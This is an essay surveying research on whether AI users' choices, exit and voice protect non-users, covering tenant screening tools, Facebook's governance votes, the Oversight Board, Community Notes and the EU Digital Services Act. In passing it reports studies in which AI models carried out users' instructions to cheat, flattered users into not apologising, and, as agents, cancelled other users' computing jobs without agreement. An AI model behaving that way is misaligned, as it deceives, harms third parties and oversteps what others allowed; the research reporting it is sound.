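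The evidence that a majority opposes AI is weaker. The 2026 PNAS version of *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, states that competition can spread a technology "even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban". In the main experiment, a majority favoured a ban only among parents who had just read about lower test scores. The question also gave parents only two options, AI as it is or no AI at all. Many might prefer a tutoring program that guides students without giving them the answers, and the field experiment on quantitative reasoning found little or no lasting harm from that kind of tool.

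The researchers also asked parents who favoured a ban why they still let their own teenager use AI. The most common type of answer, given by about 20 per cent, mentioned children falling behind. The researchers treat this figure as a minimum because open-ended answers measure motives imprecisely. When asked directly in the experiment with 200 parents, a majority said that not using AI put their child at a disadvantage, and that they would not allow their child to use it if other children did not. Still, parents' stated motives are weaker evidence for a trap than the way their offers changed with other families' behaviour.

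### Do users consider other people when they choose?

A parent may feel sorry for the children who fall behind and still buy the subscription. If such feelings often changed what people bought, we could learn more from adoption figures about non-users, because users would have considered non-users' interests. Someone who thought an AI notetaker was unfair to her colleagues would leave it off, so its popularity would be evidence that most users thought it fair.

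*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) was an early test of whether people buy what they think is right. Its six online surveys in the United States described situations in which a driverless car could not save everyone. In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Participants approved of the car that minimised deaths and were glad for other people to own one.

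These participants mostly did not favour a law that made all cars minimise deaths, although one might expect them to if people vote by their values, as Buchanan suggested. Average support for legal enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale, and the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with one. Parents in the AI experiments were more willing to restrict everyone, perhaps because a ban would have relieved pressure on them, whereas the car law would have put their own families at risk.

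The surveys date from 2015, when very few people had ridden in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. The dilemma in the surveys will also seldom arise on the road. They also noted that if driverless cars prevent most crashes, pedestrians benefit when people buy them, even if the cars would put the passenger first in an emergency. A law against putting the passenger first could then lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to driverless cars. Pedestrians might do best if cars that protect the passenger first sold well, but the sales would not be evidence of this, because the buyers chose those cars for their own protection.

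People can also harm others through a system without deciding to do so very explicitly. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants roll a die in private and report the result, with a payment of one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. When people reported their own rolls, about 95 per cent were honest. Others handed the reporting to a machine:

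- If they had to write a rule for each possible roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports.
- If they trained the machine by choosing a set of examples, about half did.
- If they set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that cheating feels less like cheating when a machine works out the details. Similarly, a landlord who would never write a rule rejecting everyone with a housing voucher might gladly ask a tool to minimise missed rent, which could have much the same effect. But the people in the study who turned the dial to profit could guess what the machine would do, whereas a landlord may sincerely not know.

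The die-rolling task has no obvious victim apart from the experiment's funder. In a later task, the victim was the Red Cross, a charity most participants strongly supported. Participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the charity. They intended to declare 83 per cent of their income on average when they gave written instructions to AI models, compared with 85 per cent when they instructed a person. That difference is small, and the researchers found no clear difference in the die-rolling task with written instructions. So people do not always ask for worse behaviour from machines than from other people.

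The agents' responses differed much more. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-rolling task. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating considerably. But the results show that automation can remove a protection for other people. An employee who is told to treat somebody unfairly may refuse, and that person benefits without knowing it.

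In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If customers in a real market choose the same way, the most widely adopted system could be the one that cheats best on their behalf. But the stakes were only a few cents a roll, and a business with a reputation to protect might choose more carefully.

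Users may also be unaware that a system is turning them against someone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

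In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then compared flattering replies with more critical ones. Two used invented conflicts, and in the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattery made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This willingness fell by 28 and 21 per cent in the experiments with invented conflicts and by 10 per cent in the one with real conflicts. Yet participants rated the flattering replies more highly, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also found that the flattering model mentioned the other person and their perspective less often.

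The other person in the quarrel did not choose the chatbot and may never learn that it was involved. If its flattery keeps the user from apologising to her, the flattery harms her and also makes the user more likely to return. Return visits would then be slight evidence against the system having good effects on other people. These findings call for some caution because the experiments measured what participants said they would do, and in the real conflicts nobody heard from the other person. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, but a company that tracked only return visits would have no reason to find out.

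### When everyone has their own assistant

People can do worse together when each adopts a system that works well alone, even if none of them wants to gain at anyone's expense. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared having one AI agent serve everyone with giving each person their own agent when several people share something scarce. The researchers tested five recent models in simulations where people shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar or a group booking.

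The gap was widest when 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs they wanted to run overnight. A single agent using Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message one another, they achieved 30 per cent. With a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, the single agent achieved 32 per cent and the separate agents 12 per cent.

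Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while agents using Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it. But a researcher whose job was cancelled might still object, since she never agreed to let a colleague's assistant decide which work was worth finishing.

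But much of the failure came from agents that did too little. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every group size.

One person's needs can get lost in the group bookings. In each scenario, somebody made a particular request, such as to order only a side dish or to eat early because of when she took her medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a group of separate agents did. The agent placing the order was sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of the completed group runs, but received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. In most runs, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request, such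 as removing a dish someone had asked for.

Separate agents do not have to do worse than a single agent. In the fully booked clinic, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if a routine patient moved to another time. A case counted as a success only if both patients ended up with an appointment. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases and a single agent in 84.3 per cent. With clearer instructions about how to book, the separate agents reached 95.3 per cent and overtook the single agent.

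Paliskara and colleagues assigned people their agents, so the experiments do not show which arrangement users would choose, but they suggest why early adoption could mislead. The researchers picked tasks that current models can handle for one person at a time, so someone who tried an assistant before her colleagues had one would probably find it worked well. She might recommend it to all of them, and the trouble would begin only after they started using it. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to learn from gradual release, because some effects on other people may not exist until a system is popular.

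Individual users may also be unable to fix the problem themselves. For the group bookings, the researchers tried a rule that no agent could place an order until it had read all its messages. They reran cases in which Opus 5 agents had ignored a request, and the request was honoured in 73 per cent of them with the rule, compared with 46 per cent without it. A user cannot get this protection by choosing a better assistant for herself, because the rule has to bind whichever agent places the order.

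## Can users who leave protect people who cannot?

Customers who dislike how a product treats other people can stop paying for it. If enough did, the company would have a financial reason to protect non-users, who have no say themselves. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of when leaving has this kind of effect.

Hirschman starts with a firm whose product gets worse for some avoidable reason. Some customers go elsewhere, and the managers notice the fall in revenue, look for the cause and fix it. This works best if customers differ in how alert they are, because some must leave for the managers to notice a problem, and others must stay long enough for the firm to recover. Customers can leave without having to persuade anyone, which makes leaving easy but also means the managers learn little about what went wrong.

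Firms sometimes learn nothing when users leave. Hirschman pointed out that when competing firms share a fault, each may lose dissatisfied customers to the others and gain theirs in return. If landlords change screening vendors because of inaccurate reports, every vendor could end up with as many subscribers as before.

Easy exit can also weaken voice. *Exit Left* (Taylor, 2016) discusses Hirschman's example of declining state schools, where the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children to private schools. These parents would also have fought hardest for improvement, so the schools lose their best critics. *Taking Voice Seriously* (Schoppa) notes that the officials in charge may even welcome having fewer complaints. Hirschman used "loyalty" for the attachment that makes some people stay and complain when they could leave.

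Something similar could happen to a screening vendor. Suppose a few of its subscribers are landlords who worry about wrongful rejections. They are the most likely to complain on applicants' behalf, and also the most likely to cancel. Cancelling may help the people who apply to them. But the vendor keeps the landlords who never raised the subject, and people who apply to those landlords lose the only customers who might have complained for them.

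Hirschman also thought that nobody can completely leave a public good or a public harm. Parents who pay for a private school still live among people educated in state schools, so they have a selfish reason to care about those schools after leaving, and perhaps to stay and push for improvements instead. A meeting host who cancels his AI notetaker is in a similar position, because other people's notetakers can still record him. When a product harms non-users too, people who stop using it are still exposed to that harm.

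The rejected tenant starts out in that position, and she can't pressure a landlord by refusing to rent from him after he has turned her down.

### The case for exit

Political theorists have usually trusted voice more than exit. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that they have neglected exit as a form of power suited to people whom nobody listens to. Complaining effectively takes time, education and organisation. As Schoppa summarises the argument, people without these tend to stay silent. Leaving can demand less of them, and the possibility that they will leave gives those in charge a reason to listen.

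Warren starts from the principle that democracy should include everyone a collective decision may affect, so his argument should cover the tenant as well as the landlord. But he requires exit to be "enabled and institutionalized", meaning that institutions must make it a realistic choice for people with little money. *Exit, Voice, and Democracy* (2011), a blog post about his article, uses employment as an example. Anyone may legally quit an oppressive job, but full employment or a guaranteed minimum income makes quitting much easier. The post objects that Warren relies too heavily on the state to provide such help.

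Taylor goes further than Warren. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they live under someone else's arbitrary power. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of such power, "the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will" in another person's choices. A worker with several job offers doesn't have to put up with an abusive foreman. She may not even have to resign, because an employer who knows she could leave has a reason to restrain the foreman first.

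Taylor sets three conditions for exit to restrain power in this way. The law must allow people to leave, they must be able to afford it, and their departure must harm the person who might abuse them. He accepts Hirschman's worry about the people who stay behind. As leaving becomes cheaper, he expects the most vulnerable to lose at first, because better-off people leave and stop complaining. The most vulnerable gain only when they can afford to leave too, so he wants governments to give them information, relocation vouchers or a basic income. He generally prefers this to having officials regulate the powerful directly, because officials can also abuse their discretion.

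A tenant may meet the first two conditions, since she is free to apply elsewhere and might be able to afford other flats. She does not meet the third, because neither the vendor nor the landlord loses much when she goes elsewhere. A relocation voucher would let her apply in another city, but if landlords there subscribe to the same tool, its vendor will have the same records about her.

The landlord's ability to leave could protect the tenant when their interests coincide, as when a tool rejects so many good tenants that landlords stop using it. But Taylor's own theory gives a reason not to rely on this. In his main examples, the person who can leave is the person the power threatens. If the tenant is safe only while landlords find her safety profitable, they can still have her rejected at will. She depends on them for protection in roughly the way that the wives and workers Taylor describes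 depend on a kind husband or foreman.

Schoppa disputes the idea that power comes only from being able to leave, which he attributes to a formal model by the political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder. They use the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could take its money abroad. Workers could not make the same threat. In this model, a government gives way only to people who can leave and whom it needs to keep. A vendor in the government's place would give way to landlords and ignore applicants.

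Schoppa replies that people who cannot escape are more likely to organise. A dictator who makes water five times more expensive risks an uprising because nobody can do without water. Smaller protests also matter because governments can learn from them whom a policy is hurting. He therefore expects institutions to respond best when leaving is either very easy or almost impossible. He expects them to respond worst when choice is limited, because leaving is too hard for most people to threaten it, but enough people have some way out to weaken any collective protest. His argument is theoretical, and he calls for experiments and observational studies to test it.

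*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a formal model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, and tests it on tweets to major US airlines. But a passenger on a delayed flight knows which airline to blame and is sitting among other people with the same complaint. Rejected rental applicants seldom meet one another or know which company screened them, so even if every landlord in a city used the same screening company, the applicants might not discover that they shared a problem.

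### What users have used their power for

Users have sometimes forced large technology companies to change course. Steinsson's *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms* examined protests by users of Wikipedia, Facebook, Digg and Reddit over the life of each site. It found that users had most power early on, when the platform needed them and they could easily go elsewhere. Once a platform is dominant, leaving by oneself means a loss, as it did for the students on TikTok, and it is hard to get everyone to leave together. A dominant platform still responds to advertisers and governments, which can hurt it more directly, so its users increasingly have to persuade them to act.

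Facebook's internal messages, which antitrust lawsuits made public, show how much competition mattered. By early 2011 its main rival, Myspace, was losing users quickly. That summer, Facebook began to remove people's ability to untag themselves in photos. It shelved the change after reports that Google was building a rival network. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote that "for the first time, we have real competition". But Facebook's survey that year found that people who tried Google's network had trouble persuading their friends to join, and by early 2012 the company's researchers no longer considered Google a serious competitor.

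Steinsson finds an exception where users secure lasting powers while a platform is still young. In 2002, an editor of the Spanish Wikipedia feared that the site would carry advertising and persuaded most of its small group of core editors to start a copy elsewhere. About six months later, the copy had roughly six times as many entries as the original. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales then committed to keeping the site free of advertisements, and the Spanish editors came back.

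The successful revolts in these cases mostly concerned users' own privacy, data and unpaid work, or the way a site treated its contributors and staff. In one of them, Digg gave more weight to its users' anger than to a non-user's legal claim. In 2007, its users shared a code that made it easier to copy HD-DVD discs. Digg complied when the code's owner demanded its removal, but users kept reposting it in protest until Digg reversed its decision and accepted the risk of a lawsuit.

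Users had much less success with a Reddit forum for sexualised photographs of underage girls. The forum was contentious among Reddit's users, but they never organised a revolt against the company's permissive rules. Steinsson suggests that such a revolt was harder to organise than one demanding a manager's resignation, because users would first have had to agree on which forums to prohibit and how to pressure the company. Reddit banned the forum in 2011, less than two weeks after a CNN report on it, but let copies remain. Steinsson concludes that Reddit responded far more to media coverage than to its users, because coverage could frighten advertisers and lead to legal trouble.

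Facebook also responded to pressure from advertisers, quickly expanding its prohibitions on hate speech when businesses organised a boycott in 2020, although it left exceptions for prominent politicians. People who don't use a platform may therefore do better to appeal to its advertisers than to its users. That won't help the tenant, because the landlords who use a screening vendor's service are also the ones who pay for it.

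Four platforms are a small sample, and Steinsson warns that his theory may apply only where users provide a platform's content for free. Someone who changes chatbots doesn't need her friends to change with her. People who use AI assistants may therefore keep more of their power as a product grows, unless something else ties them to it.

### Leaving an AI assistant

One such tie is the information an assistant gathers about its user. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect people to eventually rely on a single AI agent for most of what they do online. After several years, the agent would have so much information about its user that a rival could not serve her as well. They thought this had already begun in 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT use all of a user's past conversations and Google let Gemini use search history.

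Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, says that users cannot take this accumulated context to a rival provider. That is too strong if the context includes the conversations themselves, which ChatGPT lets people download. But a file of old chats is not the same as an assistant already adapted to its user's preferences. Neither Stanger nor Kapoor and colleagues measure how often the prospect of losing this context stops people from switching, so its effect on switching is uncertain.

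Stanger wants people to be able to move their context between AI providers as they can move a phone number between carriers. She considers this essential to freedom because someone who cannot leave "is a subject" rather than a citizen. By that test, portability between screening vendors would make landlords citizens but leave applicants as subjects. It could even make an applicant worse off, because a mistake about her may carry over if the landlord's new vendor imports his old files.

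Kapoor and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy. They distinguish *platform agents*, which serve the company that controls them, from *agent advocates*, which act only for their users. An agent advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could collect posts from several social networks in one place, or set up a group chat among people on different messaging services, so that people could leave one of them without losing touch with friends. To make this possible, they call for capable AI models that platforms do not own, affordable computing power, and rules that stop platforms from blocking their users' agents.

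An applicant could have an agent advocate too. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that these agents could help organise users against a platform. They might also help rejected applicants find one another and compare their reports, or find landlords who read applications themselves. This would give applicants some of the voice they now lack. But a landlord wouldn't have to answer an applicant's agent, and his own agent would be just as loyal to him.

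Kapoor and colleagues propose clearinghouses for problems between people with conflicting interests, which they don't claim loyal agents would solve. These independent services would handle transactions between agents, watch for harm to third parties and offer a remedy for misconduct. A clearinghouse could protect an applicant even if no landlord changed vendors. But it would need the power to make landlords' agents use it when dealing with applicants, and it wouldn't get that power from landlords' choice of agent or their freedom to leave.

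### Ten landlords and one tool

An applicant's best protection against a landlord's bad decision is often the chance to apply to another landlord. Suppose a woman applies to ten landlords, each of whom rejects 30 per cent of applicants with records like hers. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

Now suppose that *k* of the ten landlords follow one screening tool, which also rejects 30 per cent of such applicants. Those *k* landlords all give her the same answer, so they make one judgement between them. Together with the 10 − *k* landlords who decide for themselves, they make 11 − *k* separate judgements, and the probability that all ten reject her is

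0.3^(11 − *k*).

| Landlords using the tool | Separate judgements | Probability that all ten reject her | Applicants shut out, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0006% | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.07% | 729 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.7% | 27,000 |
| 9 | 2 | 9% | 90,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 30% | 300,000 |

As *k* rises, each landlord still rejects 30 per cent of these applicants, so a landlord who looked only at his own records would see no change. An applicant who tries all ten can still expect three rejections on average, but the rejections increasingly fall on the same people. Others gain, because the probability that all ten landlords accept an applicant rises from about 3 per cent to 70 per cent.

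Most of the increase comes late in adoption. When half the landlords use the tool, it shuts out fewer than one applicant in a thousand, so a city could try it for years and see little sign of trouble. The tool may be just as accurate when the tenth landlord subscribes as when the first did, but by then the landlords using it have together left applicants no way to avoid it.

The calculation assumes that landlords who don't use the tool judge independently, but real landlords often look at the same credit histories and dislike the same things in an applicant. Suppose that 10 per cent of these applicants have a mark on their record that leads every landlord to reject them. Each landlord rejects about 22 per cent of the others independently, which keeps the overall rejection rate at 30 per cent. Then all ten landlords reject about 10 per cent of applicants before any of them adopts the tool.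 If all ten adopt it, that share triples to 30 per cent, whereas under full independence it grows about fifty-thousandfold. The effect would be smaller still if landlords sometimes overruled the tool. Adoption still increases the share of applicants rejected everywhere, but the table's figures are not estimates for a real city.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a special moral concern on its own. A landlord with an odd dislike of left-handed tenants is foolish, but those tenants can rent from someone else. As with Lazar's tank, the complaint is about the combined effect, which arises here when one algorithm, or several built from the same data, makes decisions in many places. The same arbitrary judgement can then exclude a person from a wide range of opportunities.

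In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied separately built commercial systems that process text, images and speech. They found that some people received wrong results from every available system, and that this happened more often than it would if the systems' errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The study did not test tenant-screening tools, so it does not show how often two screening vendors would wrongly flag the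 same applicant. But it is a reason not to assume that every new vendor provides an independent judgement.

The table also supports the best argument for relying on users to leave. If all ten landlords use the tool and one goes back to judging applicants himself, the share of applicants whom every landlord rejects falls from 30 per cent to 9 per cent. Of every thousand applicants, 210 whom every landlord had rejected would now have one willing to take them. He has only one flat, so most of them would still need somewhere else to live, but two or three more such landlords would make a large difference to them.

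Whether he gains by leaving depends on how often the tool was wrong about those people. If it was often wrong, he can choose among reliable tenants whom his nine competitors have refused, and he may profit. If it was mostly right, he takes on the tenants most likely to miss their rent. He may not know which until he has let the flat, so subscribing is safer for a landlord who can't afford several months without rent. He could also look for a better tool, but if both vendors buy their records from the same supplier, the applicant may get the same answer.

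## What happened when platforms offered a say?

People who cannot escape a decision by leaving may still be able to influence it by speaking up. Hirschman counted both complaints and votes as voice, but a company can ignore a complaint, whereas it may have promised to obey a vote. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) uses separate terms for the two. *Affective voice*, such as a debate, expresses feelings or opinions to persuade whoever is in charge. *Effective voice*, such as a vote, has a binding effect through a process that people can see.

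Frey and Schneider find plenty of affective voice online, such as complaints, which anyone can post and which can reach millions of people. They find very little effective voice. For example, members of an online group usually can't vote out its moderator. Some features also give users less power than they appear to. A woman can mute an account that posts altered pictures of her, but other people can still see them.

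Frey and Schneider value both kinds of voice. They write mainly about users of online communities, but for people who never joined, it also matters whether a procedure lets them take part at all.

### Facebook's three votes

Facebook came closer than most companies to giving its users an effective say. In early 2009 it changed its terms of use, and many users took the new wording to mean that it could keep their posts forever. After protests it withdrew the change, drafted new governing documents and let users vote on them. It promised to follow the result if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2012 it held two more votes on revised terms and a revised policy on personal data.

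| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 60 million | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% for the existing documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 300 million | 88% for the existing documents | Adopted the new ones and ended voting |

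Turnout in Facebook's three site governance votes, held in 2009, June 2012 and December 2012, never reached 1 per cent, and Facebook adopted its own proposal each time. Voters supported the 2009 proposal but opposed both 2012 proposals by about seven to one. The December proposal also removed the clause that allowed users to vote, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012). The 2009 turnout comes from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, the June 2012 count from the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, and the December result from *Our Site Governance Vote* by Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president (Schrage, 2012).

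Facebook gave two reasons for abolishing the votes. A certain number of comments on a proposal triggered a vote, and Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, argued that this rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Facebook could have fixed that by changing the trigger. It also said it had become a public company and now answered to regulators around the world. This argument is better because regulators can protect people who have no account. But regulators enforce the law and would not normally choose between two lawful privacy policies on users' behalf.

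Not voting is weak evidence that users agreed. Facebook notified people by email and in their news feeds, which partly meets Simmons's conditions for consent by silence, but abstaining was also a sensible response to the threshold. A vote for the old documents could bind Facebook only if about 300 million people took part, about 450 times as many as did. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the threshold and the one-week voting period were difficult to meet, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*.

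A lower threshold might not have helped much. Frey and Schneider mention a Madrid website on which the city council must consider any proposal that 1 per cent of residents support. On Facebook, 1 per cent would have meant 10 million votes, far more than users cast. Users may not have known about the votes, found the terms too obscure, or disliked both options. By 2012, researchers had already called the first vote, held in 2009, "democracy theatre". Facebook's general counsel had said after that vote that the company would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it was still 30 per cent in 2012.

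Comments seem to have changed more than votes did. Schrage reported in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the company had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made dozens of substantive changes in response. In December 2012 it clarified how it would share data with affiliated companies after users and regulators raised the subject. So affective voice had some influence at Facebook, although the procedure meant to bind the company never did. But Facebook chose which comments to accept, and it is the source for these figures.

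Los Angeles Times' *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote* (2012) reported that the ballot allowed one vote per account. This gave users a more equal say than a market does, since a heavy user's vote counted no more than anyone else's. People without accounts had no vote, although users were uploading photographs and contact details of people who had never joined. Even a turnout of 300 million would not have solved that problem, because a majority of users has no more right to give away a stranger's phone number than the friend who has it in his address book.

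### A court for posts

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later set up the Oversight Board, which works more like a court. The Board began taking cases in 2020 and decides whether particular posts on Meta's platforms should stay up. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and Meta funds it through a trust. Meta has promised to carry out each ruling unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but can reject them. In Frey and Schneider's terms, the Board has effective voice over individual posts and affective voice over the rules that apply to them.

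A user can appeal to the Oversight Board if Meta has removed her post. Since 2021, a user who reported someone else's post has also been able to appeal if Meta left it up. Both have to go through Meta's own appeals first, and the process is designed for people with accounts. Meta can also refer cases. The Board hears very few cases. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published twelve decisions, overturning Meta in nine of them. Because the Board picks difficult and significant cases, those nine reversals don't show that Meta gets three-quarters of its decisions wrong.

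Some of the Board's most important cases concern people who did not write the post. In 2024 it ruled on two sexual images made with AI that resembled female public figures, one Indian and one American. An Instagram user had reported the Indian image, but Meta's system automatically closed both the report and the user's appeal because nobody reviewed either within 48 hours. Meta took the image down only after the Board selected the case. The Board held that both images broke Meta's rules. News outlets had covered the American image, so Meta had already added it to a database that blocks copies, but it had not added the Indian one.

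The Board considered the harm to the two women, but its procedure did not require either of them to take part. They depended on someone with an account to notice the image, report it and persist after two automatic closures. A year earlier, the Board had let Meta keep a video up behind a warning screen, even though it showed the faces of Armenian prisoners of war, because it also showed possible war crimes. Meta had referred that case itself. The prisoners had an obvious interest in the outcome but could hardly have filed an appeal. It is valuable that a careful panel can take such people into account, but they cannot make it do so.

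In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The Board could not suspend these changes, because its binding power covers only particular posts. In April it criticised them as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and said that Meta had not published any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked the company to assess the effects of the new rules on vulnerable groups.

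One of the decisions the Board published that day involved two videos, one of a transgender woman being confronted for using a women's bathroom and one of a transgender girl who had won a race. A majority of the Board agreed with Meta that the videos should stay up. Some of Meta's harassment rules apply only if the person targeted reports the post themselves, and the Board recommended letting people nominate someone else to report for them. Requiring a self-report makes sense for jokes between friends, which an outsider could mistake for abuse, but it poorly protects someone who isn't on the platform and may not know the post exists.

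### Corrections that both sides accept

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a system modelled on Community Notes, which the social network X has run since 2021, originally under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X does not simply show the notes with the most support. It first estimates how contributor *u* will rate note *n* as

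rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If the two viewpoints match, their product is positive and the rating rises. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for which side it favours. In the basic version of the system, a note appears publicly if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

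Suppose 90 per cent of raters have viewpoint +1 and the rest have −1, with *μ* and *i*ᵤ set to zero to simplify the sums.

| | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Rating from the 90% | Rating from the 10% | Average rating | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Note B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.63 | No |

Note B has the higher average only because the majority likes it so much. The system instead shows Note A, which people on both sides find fairly helpful. This protects minorities better than Facebook's ballots did, because the larger side can't get a note published just by outnumbering the smaller one. Raters also have effective voice, at least while X keeps the system, because their ratings determine which notes appear without a manager's approval.

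The drawback is that most notes never appear. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed about 1.76 million notes written since 2021 and found that X had published fewer than one in ten. The rate for notes in English fell from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9 per cent in early 2025. Meta said in September 2025 that it had published 6 per cent of the first 15,000 notes its contributors wrote.

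Many of the unpublished notes were probably bad or duplicated others, but some accurate ones seem to have gone unpublished too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which someone had written an accurate note. In 74 per cent of cases, X was not showing that note to all users. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself. The figure also may not apply to other subjects, because one would expect the two sides to agree least about elections.

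Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and Saveski (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not, and found that a note cut later reposts by about 46 per cent. Notes are more effective when they appear early, because false posts often do most of their spreading within a day.

Only people with accounts on X can write or rate notes there. If a post falsely accuses a shopkeeper of theft and he is not on X, he has to hope that raters with different viewpoints know enough about him to agree on a correction. Even if they have no political reason to disagree, they may have no reason to care. The post stays up whether or not they agree on a note. A note therefore helps readers who might believe a falsehood more than it helps the victim. It does almost nothing for a woman in an altered sexual image, because her complaint doesn't depend on whether viewers think the picture is real.

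### A right to complain without an account

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, gives people rights that a company cannot withdraw. Imagine that someone posts an altered sexual image of a woman in Spain who does not have an account on the platform. She can use three procedures in turn:

- *Notice (Article 16).* Anyone can notify a platform of content that they consider illegal. She has to say where the image is and why it is illegal. The platform must tell her what it decides and how she can challenge the decision.
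- *Internal complaint (Article 20).* If the platform leaves the image up, she has at least six months to complain. The Act gives this right to "recipients of the service" and expressly includes people who have submitted a notice. The platform cannot leave her complaint entirely to software.
- *Outside dispute settlement (Article 21).* She can then go to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees. She can still go to court, because the body cannot impose a binding settlement on either side.

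She therefore has standing at every step, as long as she starts by submitting a notice herself. If a friend reports the image for her, the friend gets the right to complain under the Act. Her notice must also concern something illegal, so Article 16 does not help her if a post about her is lawful but breaks the platform's own rules. The Act protects people who post more broadly than the people they post about, because a user whose post is removed can complain whether the platform removed it for breaking the law or for breaking its own rules.

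Most disputes end in the platform's own complaints process. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions since 2024 after internal complaints, about 30 per cent of those that users challenged. In the first half of 2025, according to the Commission, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

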